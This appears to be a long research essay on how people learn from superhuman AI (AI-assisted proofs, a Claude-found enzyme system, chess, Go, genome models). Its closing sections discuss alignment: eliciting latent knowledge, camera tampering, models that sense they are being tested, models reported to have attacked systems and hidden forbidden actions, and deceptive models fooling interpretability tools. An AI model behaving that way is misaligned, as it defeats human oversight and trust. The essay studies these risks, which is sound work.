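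The details of the estimate are much less clear. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Having an outline of the strategy is compatible with Buzzard's remark, because the outline doesn't explain why the hard estimate should hold.

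On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks accepted it the next day. A person reading 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 85 years for the original and about five months for the short version. Most of the original's length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. The shorter version is weak evidence that people understand the proof, because Claude helped write it.

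Opinions differ on how long the rest will take. Alpöge expected rapid simplification, and the short version partly supports this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so few people can know all of its ingredients.

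Mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption. Reusing the idea behind the proof requires understanding it. A good test of that understanding would be to find the step that fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has a mirror symmetry like zeta's but also has zeros off the critical line.

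Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Unlike that move, which came without any reasons, the proof has Lean code that contains every reason. But people lack a version in which they can tell the few important steps from the millions of routine ones.

### Two results that people absorbed faster

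In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a concise version for experts. Claude combined earlier results into a single quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then used an inequality to show that many parts must be positive.

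A toy version has four parts, 2, 2, 2 and −1. Suppose a mathematician knows only that they add up to 5 and that their squares add up to 13. A standard inequality gives

number of positive parts ≥ (sum)² / (sum of squares) = 25 / 13 ≈ 1.9

so at least two parts must be positive. The true number is three, but the mathematician has learned something about the parts without seeing any of them.

Experts could understand this result quickly because they already knew the ideas it used. The new step was to treat all the zeros together in one form, and Anthropic's mathematicians could explain that step. These mathematicians worked for the company that made the discovery, but two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

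OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October, is probably the clearest case of people adopting a machine's result. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. A typical condition is "a is true or b is false or c is true". *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists a method that needs about 1.308ⁿ steps and explains the belief that the number of steps must grow exponentially for every method. At that rate, 100 variables take about 5 × 10¹¹ steps and 400 take about 4 × 10⁴⁶.

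The refutation is a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. To illustrate, a method that takes 2^√n steps would need about a thousand steps for 100 variables and about a million for 400, though the real method may be much less efficient. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so they lost that support when it was refuted, whether or not anyone had understood the refutation.

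The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. To simplify a proof, a person has to work out which parts matter, so the simpler proofs are better evidence of understanding than the Lean check. That evidence would be weaker if AI systems did most of the simplifying. An algorithm may also be easier to absorb than the Riemann proof because a person can follow it step by step on a small puzzle.

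### More proofs than people can read

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An expert who needed a week for each would take about 14 years to read them all, but computers can check formal proofs fast enough to keep up. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and checked them by computer, adding "not that I understood any of them".

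McBurnett also describes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his field should care less about who proves a result first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the best proof of each. Digestion has traditionally been part of proving. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* describes how Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, came to understand one of his own arguments more precisely by writing it in Lean. When Claude writes the Lean code, nobody gains understanding this way.

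De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and define a proof as something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. Their definition captures what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

A human proof can have the opposite problem. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had studied it for months and thought it promising. Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in the 940-page draft within hours. The draft's ideas may still be valuable, but readers can't yet rely on its conclusion.

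Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. Boston Review lists several definitions, including reconstructing the plan behind the proof and being able to carry out the reasoning. By early December 2026, mathematicians had reconstructed part of the plan of the Riemann proof, but nobody appeared to have shown that they could carry out its hard estimate without a machine.

### An enzyme system with no known function

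A discovery in biology doesn't come with a proof that a computer can check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that AI agents had found an unfamiliar set of genes in phages (bacterial viruses). The company calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into DNA.

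*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude agents to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review.

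ART has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene, and a stretch of DNA with similar units repeated at even intervals. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, then counted them and searched the literature for similar systems. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues traced this observation to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This helps explain how Claude noticed ART but not what ART does.

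ART resembles CRISPR in its layout. In CRISPR, a row of repeats stores RNA guides that direct proteins to matching DNA. ART has a row of 3 to 21 repeats but none of the protein genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic points out that the few known systems with similar features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but the similar layout doesn't establish that ART can do any of these things.

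Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them. But Yoon and colleagues have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs.

The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, reports that Anthropic still needs to find out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage controls the system. Standard experiments could address each of these:

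| Open question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| Is the enzyme active? | Mix the purified enzyme with RNA and look for DNA copies |
| Does it copy ART's own RNAs? | Sequence the new DNA in infected cells and look for matches |
| What do the RNAs target? | Compare the parts that differ between them with the genomes of bacteria and other phages |
| What does the partner protein do? | Delete its gene and see how the infection changes |

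Anthropic notes that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, long before it led to medicines. ART is at a similar stage. There is good evidence that it exists and that phages use its DNA to make RNA. Unlike readers of the Riemann proof, biologists can't find the missing explanation by studying Claude's output more closely, because the output doesn't contain it.

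## Outputs or internals: what the cases have in common and where they differ

ART is a real discovery that came without an explanation. In such a case, researchers can experiment on the thing itself or look inside the system that found it. The eight cases cover learning from outputs and learning from internals, and they give different answers to the six questions:

| Case | Ahead of people? | Knowledge inside? | Does it use it? | New? | True? | Can people learn it? |
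|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | Yes | Probably | Untested for new concepts | Unclear | AlphaZero marked the answers | Perhaps; no control group |
| Go | Yes | Not examined | Yes, it plays the moves | Yes, some corner patterns | Mostly; players won more | Yes, in the opening |
| Protein models | Yes | Yes, known biology | A few features do | Candidates only | New claims untested | Untested |
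| Evo 2 | On some tasks | Yes, known biology | Barely tested | Candidates only | New claims untested | Untested |
| BPNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Nanog spacing | Mostly; spacing not edited in cells | Easy to state; untested |
| Alzheimer's signal | Unclear | Yes, fragment length | Probably | Partly | Tentative; 25 people | Easy to state; untested |
| Orbits and folding | At prediction | Partly | Rarely shown | Mostly not | Known laws, yes | Already known |
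| Proofs and ART | Yes | In the answer itself | In the answer itself | Yes | Proofs yes; ART's job unknown | Some proofs quickly |

No case clearly passes all six tests. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest. The algorithm is in the model's answer, so nobody had to search the model for it. The refutation passes if people, rather than their AI tools, did most of the work on the simpler proofs that followed. BPNet's rule about the spacing of Nanog motifs misses two, because nobody has changed the spacing in living cells or tested whether biologists who know the rule predict binding better. The second of these tests may be too strict for biology, where researchers use a rule to plan experiments and rarely need to apply it in their heads.

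The broadest evidence that people gain from AI comes from learning from its outputs. Go professionals improved after strong programs became available, while players without access did not, and younger players began to win more often. But a student can copy a good move without knowing when it stops being good. The players' gains were largest in the opening, where memory helps most, so much of what they learned may be imitation. People can also learn the strategy behind the outputs. In Brinkmann and colleagues' network game, many people could explain the machine's strategy after watching it, but that strategy was far simpler than the ideas behind good Go moves.

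Studies of internals make more specific claims than studies of outputs. BPNet's rule predicts which spacings between Nanog motifs most help Nanog bind, and an experiment could show it to be wrong, whereas a Go move comes with no such claim about other positions. But no internals case has produced knowledge that is new, confirmed and taught to people. The BPNet rule is new and has experimental support, but nobody has tested whether people can learn it. Four grandmasters studied the chess concepts, but it is unclear whether the concepts were new. Biologists could already name most of the well-supported features in protein and genome models. The difference in results between the two approaches partly reflects practice time, since Go professionals studied daily for years and the grandmasters had an hour.

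### Would a simpler method have found the same thing?

Looking inside a model takes effort, so it matters what researchers could have found by studying the system's outputs or analysing the training data with ordinary statistics instead.

| What researchers got from the internals | Simpler method | Would it have found the same? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Collecting moves that surprise strong players | Nobody has tried |
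| Protein features for missing labels | Searching other databases | Yes, for two of three examples |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | geNomad, a standard detector | Yes, more accurately |
| BPNet's spacing rule | Counting motifs in the genome | No, earlier searches missed it |
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Comparing the measurements directly | Probably |
| Force in orbit networks | Analysing the orbits | Yes, as Newton did |

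In the chess experiment, the grandmasters studied only AlphaZero's lines of play, which are outputs. The researchers used vectors from its internals just to select and group those lines.

Press and Golubev provide a partial comparison, because their method, BinProp, finds rules without using an engine's activations. They tested it against an earlier method that uses probes to read 21 familiar concepts from Leela's network. A language model then writes a commentary based on the five most relevant concepts. With Claude Fable 5 as the language model, the commentary scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for the same model without help and 0.296 with BinProp.

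The comparison favored BinProp, which had first tested its rules on 200,000 positions with engine scores, while the commentaries had to be translated into code and scored zero if the translation failed. The score also measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. The probes covered only familiar concepts, so the result provides little evidence about AlphaZero's vectors. For a fairer test, researchers could extract vectors from Leela, which is open source, turn each into a yes-or-no rule by choosing a threshold for its score, and grade them on the same positions as BinProp's rules.

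BPNet is the best evidence that analysing a model can reveal something ordinary methods miss, but finding the spacing rule did not depend entirely on the model's internals. Attribution scores and virtual experiments both showed the pattern, and the virtual experiments need only the network's predictions for invented sequences. A statistical method, MEPP, also found a similar pattern for Sox2 motifs near Nanog sites, so ordinary statistics might have found the rule if somebody had known to look for it.

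A simple check can also cast doubt on an apparent gain from a model's internals. Cai and colleagues describe BioReason, a system that feeds Evo 2's activations into a language model. The language model alone was 49% accurate at judging whether a DNA variant causes disease. Adding Evo 2 raised this to 80%, which suggested that the activations supplied knowledge the language model lacked. But researchers later found that BioReason was just as accurate with shuffled biological inputs as with intact ones, so at least part of its success may have come from something other than the DNA.

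To settle the question, researchers would need matched teams with the same time, computing power and laboratory budget. One team would get only the training data, a second could also ask the model for as many predictions as it liked, and a third would get all of this plus the model's internals. Each team would submit a ranked list of claims before any testing, and people who did not know which team had made a claim would check it. The differences between the teams' results would show how much each kind of access adds. There would need to be several teams of each kind, because one talented researcher could otherwise decide the result.

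Such a study would be large. If 30% of the claims from teams with the internals held up, compared with 15% from teams without them, each side would need about 120 tested claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting with chess and Go would be quicker, because an engine can check a claim in seconds. Organisers could also train a network on simulated data that follows a rule only they know, then see which teams find it. Planted rules may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them would not guarantee success in biology.

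### Why some extractions succeed

The more successful cases tend to share three conditions. One is that people could query the system freely. Go players showed little measurable improvement from AlphaGo's published games, but improved once they could try any position on Leela Zero. BPNet's users could move one motif at a time and keep everything else the same. A fixed set of outputs rarely contains the comparison a learner needs, because natural sequences and tournament games seldom differ in just one way.

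Another condition is an easy check outside the system, which can correct a false lesson. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI. The person and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people received both explanations and feedback on the results, but tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. This pattern comes from comparing different studies, so feedback may not be the cause, and the paper calls for experiments that vary it directly.

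Small errors in an explanation can also stop people from learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions over 20 practice rounds, with feedback after each one. The explanations they saw were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, depending on the group. Only the group with fully correct explanations did better than guessing during practice, starting around the seventh round. This was an exploratory analysis, and the 85% group may have been improving slowly. The result is still a concern for work on features, because some of the descriptions that language models write for them are wrong.

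A simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues supports the need for a visible check. The machines had a discovery rate 1,000 times that of the simulated people, but their discoveries lasted only when learners could identify the best performer and copy it. When learners chose a teacher at random, the machines made no lasting difference.

The last condition is that existing terms nearly cover the discovery. Biologists already had terms for motifs and for the turn of the DNA helix, so they could state the Nanog rule by combining them. Fragment length was also a familiar measurement, and the proof that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeros are on the critical line used ideas that experts knew. By contrast, Schut and colleagues couldn't name AlphaZero's concepts, and mathematicians still struggle with the hard estimate in the Riemann proof. An idea that existing terms nearly cover is easier to teach,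 because only one piece of it is new. It is also easier to notice, because researchers search for features that match known labels and may pass over stranger ones. The successful cases may therefore reflect the search methods as much as what people can learn.

### Asking the system to teach

Language models offer another route, because people can ask them to explain what they know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that such explanation should be a central goal for AI systems that do science. It borrows a standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 called machine learning "ultra-strong" when the machine can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better afterwards. The paper warns that a persuasive explanation may not give the real basis for a conclusion, so explanations should be judged by whether people can use them correctly.

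*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people through dialogue. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, choose what to explain next, and offer help without waiting for the learner to ask the right question. The learner would also come to understand the model better. In the paper's imagined chess lesson, a model gives an AlphaZero concept a made-up name, finds a player's weak spots and sets puzzles just beyond their current ability.

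The proposed test treats a concept as a function that assigns a label to any input, such as "this position shows concept 23". The learner guesses the labels of new positions, and the researchers count how often the guesses match the function's labels. This is less demanding than the grandmasters' test, because a player can recognise a concept without finding the right move. If nobody can compute the true label, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the learner does better at a task, such as gaining Elo points. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

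The method needs a cooperative teacher, and Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting the internals instead when a model might be deceptive. Honest models can also be poor teachers, because they often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as fluent speakers can follow grammatical rules they couldn't state. Conversations are also hard to compare, because the learner's replies change the lesson. And a dialogue may miss important parts of what the model has learned, since neither side is trying to cover everything.

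Researchers have tried the prediction test on simpler material. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

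gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the explanations close, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information about that model that outsiders can't easily work out. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve.

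*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that included people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related one. GPT-4's explanations made their predictions more accurate, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Both studies show that explanations can reveal a model's habits, but neither taught anyone a skill or fact that people lacked.

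*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging trial of teaching people a skill, finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split gives one bit of information and a one-seven split gives 0.54. A program learned the strategy from examples. Language models then turned the program's rules into explanations, and experts wrote shorter explanations.

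The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 practised without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read the experts'. They then solved new problems about circuits, water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three types of problem. In a further analysis of the 56 people who had performed best at the start, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. Ai and colleagues looked at several subgroups, so this result needs replicating.

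The machine-written explanations did not help people learn, although other language models had rated them above hand-written templates from earlier studies. Ai and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too long for the task. The trial used language models from early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. It also tested fixed texts, so it doesn't show what a teacher who adapts to each learner could achieve. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern. Against the more difficult opponent, beginners, intermediate players and stronger players all did slightly better with the book's explanations than with the language model's.

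A machine's description can also influence other machines without making sense to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to Google's language model Gemma and trained only the numbers representing that word, using examples of one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one was "lack". When they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened replies from Gemini, a different Google model. People would be unlikely to guess that "lack" means brief. Longer descriptions reproduced on average 83% of the trained change in behaviour, compared with 25% for the first synonym. A description that passes a test on a language model therefore still needs testing on people.

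Most of the superhuman systems in the eight cases can't hold a conversation, so people would need a language model to interpret them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built such an interpreter, QUEEN, by connecting a small language model to the activations of Leela's network. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square. QUEEN then explained the positions that its best candidate moves led to, combined these into an explanation of the current position, and was trained on the result. Seven rounds of this raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in online blitz chess.

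QUEEN therefore doesn't yet play better than the best people. Bhaskar and colleagues judged its explanations by its playing strength, its puzzle results and the opinions of other language models, none of which measures whether a reader learns anything. Researchers could still use it for a first trial of the dialogue proposal with club players. Some players would question QUEEN about a concept, while others would spend the same time studying engine moves that illustrate it. Both groups would then say which new positions show the concept and choose a move in each, so the researchers could tell whether a player had failed to recognise the concept or failed to apply it.

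## What the cases do and do not show about aligning general AI

Chess engines and protein models each do one kind of task, but AI companies also build general systems, which write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision. Alignment research aims to make such systems pursue what people intend. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that working out what AI models are thinking seems to be of overriding importance.

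Alignment researchers hope to get knowledge out of powerful AI systems for two purposes. One is to let people use the knowledge themselves, without having to let the system act. The other is to learn things that the system represents but doesn't report, including its own aims.

### Microscope AI

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described microscope AI in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought that safety researchers had accepted too readily that somebody would have to build agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Instead, people could train a network only to predict data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and decide for themselves what to do. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of languages that the network acquired while learning to translate,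 instead of translations.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides the idea into two steps. First, engineers train a predictor on the data they want to understand and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't pursuing an objective of its own. Then they use the tools to extract what it has learned, so that people can make better decisions. The check is necessary because training rewards only good predictions, and a network might make them by planning towards some aim.

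Goodfire's Alzheimer's work resembles the second step. A doctor could use the 11-measurement formula without running Pleiades, so a hidden flaw in the model's 7 billion parameters could affect a patient only by making the formula wrong, and doctors can test the formula.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a system that predicts what cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program searches for actions that lead to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look good whatever is happening. To predict the pictures, the system may have to represent the tampering. The problem is how to train the system to report the tampering to people who see only the pictures.

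The obvious method, asking the system questions and rewarding right answers, can teach it to report what people would believe instead of what is true. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes as "tampered" or "not tampered", and in 10 of them the tampering fools them. A system that always reported the truth would match 990 labels, while one that reported what people would believe would match all 1,000. Training would favour the second system, which fails in exactly the scenes where people need help. Removing those 10 scenes doesn't solve the problem, because both systems would then match every label. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains, nothing in the training would determine which one people got.

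According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, asking the model is still the most common approach. Probes have the same weakness if researchers train them on labels that people can be wrong about. In a talk of the same name, Paul Christiano argued that a solution would provide much of what safe deployment needs even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can easily put it into words.

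### Why chess and biology are encouraging

AlphaZero learned from game results and the protein models from raw sequences, but they came to represent concepts that people recognise, such as king safety and binding sites. BPNet contained a rule about Nanog that earlier searches had missed, and biologists could state it in a sentence. Olah had guessed that networks would become easier to interpret until they reached about human level, and that their concepts would then become increasingly alien. AlphaZero plays far above human level, but four grandmasters may have learned something from its concepts.

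The cases also include latent knowledge in almost the sense that Christiano and colleagues meant. Leela's middle layers sometimes contained a winning move that was missing from its final output. One orbit network output only positions, but a probe could read the force from it almost perfectly. Christiano gives a similar example of a straightforward case, a video model that works out the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame.

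The tools also carry over between fields. Researchers used sparse autoencoders on language models before applying them to proteins and DNA, so progress on one kind of network may well help with others. All this makes it plausible that people can extract some knowledge from a general system, but they would need much more to rely on extraction for safety.

### Finding one concept and ruling out another

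In science, overlooking a concept is only a missed opportunity. Schut and colleagues could succeed by finding a few useful chess ideas, however many others they missed. But someone judging whether a model is safe can find a hundred harmless concepts and still fail by missing one dangerous one.

No researchers in the eight cases measured how much they had missed. Nobody has a list of everything AlphaZero knows that people don't, so nobody can say what share the vectors captured. Replacing GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions made its predictions much worse, which suggests that the missing part can be large.

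A model can also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining the models' internals revealed more than questions alone would have, but it also showed how easily someone could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

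One reply is that no safety method can prove that a danger is absent, and an imperfect examination still helps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous goal, and an examination detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It clears 20 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones, so the risk among cleared models falls from 10% to about 2.3%. If it detected 30%, the risk would fall only to about 7.6%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the detection rate, which we can't learn from the science cases.

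Hubinger suggests another way around the problem, which is to check for a single property that rules out deception and is easier to verify. His example is a model that chooses its output by a fixed standard, regardless of the output's consequences. This would replace a search for every possible danger with one test, but the test would have to cover the whole network, whereas BPNet's researchers needed to understand only the parts that predict binding.

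### Can people read a whole network?

In 2019, Olah thought people could eventually translate an entire network into readable code, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. The superposition hypothesis made this look harder, because it implies that individual units mix unrelated ideas, which researchers must separate first.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged that view in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and coined the name "microscope AI", examined neurons, the units inside a network that switch on for particular inputs. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. On that basis, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and people don't yet understand 2–4%. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about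 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks. He also thinks researchers misread neurons whose functions had expanded from one idea. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations researchers count and what they treat as a single function.

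Research at Anthropic suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap summarise a companion study from November 2026, which found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

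inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked a different question, how many neurons a model needs at once. The researchers switched off the weakest neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) until the model's prediction error had risen by 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family of models, the share of neurons they had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number they had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

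Both findings can be true. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons were mysterious, about 8,600 of them would be at work on every token. (The 3% comes from another model and a different way of counting neurons, so this is only an illustration.) Even if people understood every neuron in a network, the network as a whole might still be hard to understand. Every line of the Riemann proof has an exact meaning, but mathematicians still struggle to explain its main estimate.

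The dispute also affects the biology cases. Simon and Zou found that an autoencoder's features matched far more biological labels than the 320 numbers in each layer of ESM-2 did. Those numbers are what the model passes between layers, not the kind of neurons Cammarata studied, so the comparison doesn't show whether people could read a protein model's neurons directly.

Two large interpretability teams have stopped making a complete reading their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team now tries to solve particular safety problems and measures its progress on them. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because current models already need investigating. Some of these models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they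 were not allowed to take. A complete reading may still be possible, but Hubinger's check for hidden objectives would need something close to one.

### Knowledge of a domain and goals

These cases provide almost no practice at finding an AI system's goals, because researchers extracted facts and strategies from the models. DeepMind's engineers set winning as AlphaZero's goal, so nobody has to search for it. BPNet predicts measurements and Evo 2 predicts DNA letters, and nobody has had a reason to look for goals in either.

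A model's knowledge does not determine how it will act. Two general models could have the same knowledge of how to disable a camera, though only one of them would do it. A researcher who extracted that knowledge from both would not learn from it which model would disable the camera.

Good behaviour leaves the same question open, because models that work differently inside can produce the same results. Liu and colleagues' two networks both predicted ordinary orbits well, although one mainly represented ellipses and the other forces. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is a good score could behave alike in every test and differ when nobody is scoring them. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

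The orbit networks also suggest an answer to this objection, since probes could tell the two apart. If a goal affects what a model does, something in the activations must carry its influence, and researchers can test whether changing those activations changes the model's behaviour. But Liu and colleagues knew what a force and an ellipse were and could calculate both for every position, whereas nobody has a formula for wanting a good score.

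A general model may not have one stable goal. Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An examiner might therefore correctly identify a model's goal when it answers medical questions but learn little about its goal when it runs a company's servers.

### Models that notice the examination

AlphaZero computes the same activations for a chess position whether or not researchers are recording them, and its training gave it no information about researchers. A general model learns from text that includes papers on interpretability and descriptions of safety tests. It may therefore represent that somebody is examining it, and act differently.

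In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe a list of activations in words and the other to rebuild the list from that description alone. The training rewarded the pair when the rebuilt list was close to the original. Some of the descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not said so.

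That training does not reward descriptions for being accurate or making sense to people. The second copy could learn to rebuild activations from wording that misleads a human reader. Similarly, Gemma's word "lack" worked on another model but would puzzle a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

A model's outputs are less useful for learning if the model may be deceptive. Go professionals could learn from their programs' moves and evaluations because the programs had no incentive to mislead them, whereas a deceptive model can choose misleading answers. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Asking a model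 for an explanation, or holding the kind of teaching dialogue that Kim and colleagues propose, is least reliable when the model is concealing information.

A model's activations should be harder for it to falsify than its outputs, because ordinary training rewards the outputs and not how the activations look to an examiner. There is some evidence for this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still found the right answer. The conference version adds that this worked on problems harder than the ones used to train the probes.

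Mallen and colleagues' models gave wrong answers but were not trained to hide the right ones from a probe. Hubinger thinks interpretability tools are unlikely to catch a deceptive model that tries to trick them. Engineers could also create this problem by accident, because a model trained to look good to an interpretability tool may learn to fool it, as Olah and his co-authors warned. The Go program that beat KataGo found a weakness that ordinary opponents had not exposed, and a model trained against a tool might find similar weaknesses in the tool.

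### Questions without a laboratory

Researchers could test BPNet's predictions in living cells and check chess ideas with an engine. There is no comparable way to measure what a model intends, so an examiner who seems to find a harmful intention in a model's activations, or finds none, cannot check that result as the researchers could check theirs.

Part of alignment does have outside checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because a benchmark could show whether a method reduced them. AI agents developed training methods for each fault, and their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers. The paper contrasts these faults with eliciting latent knowledge, where people have to judge the results and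 may not notice errors.

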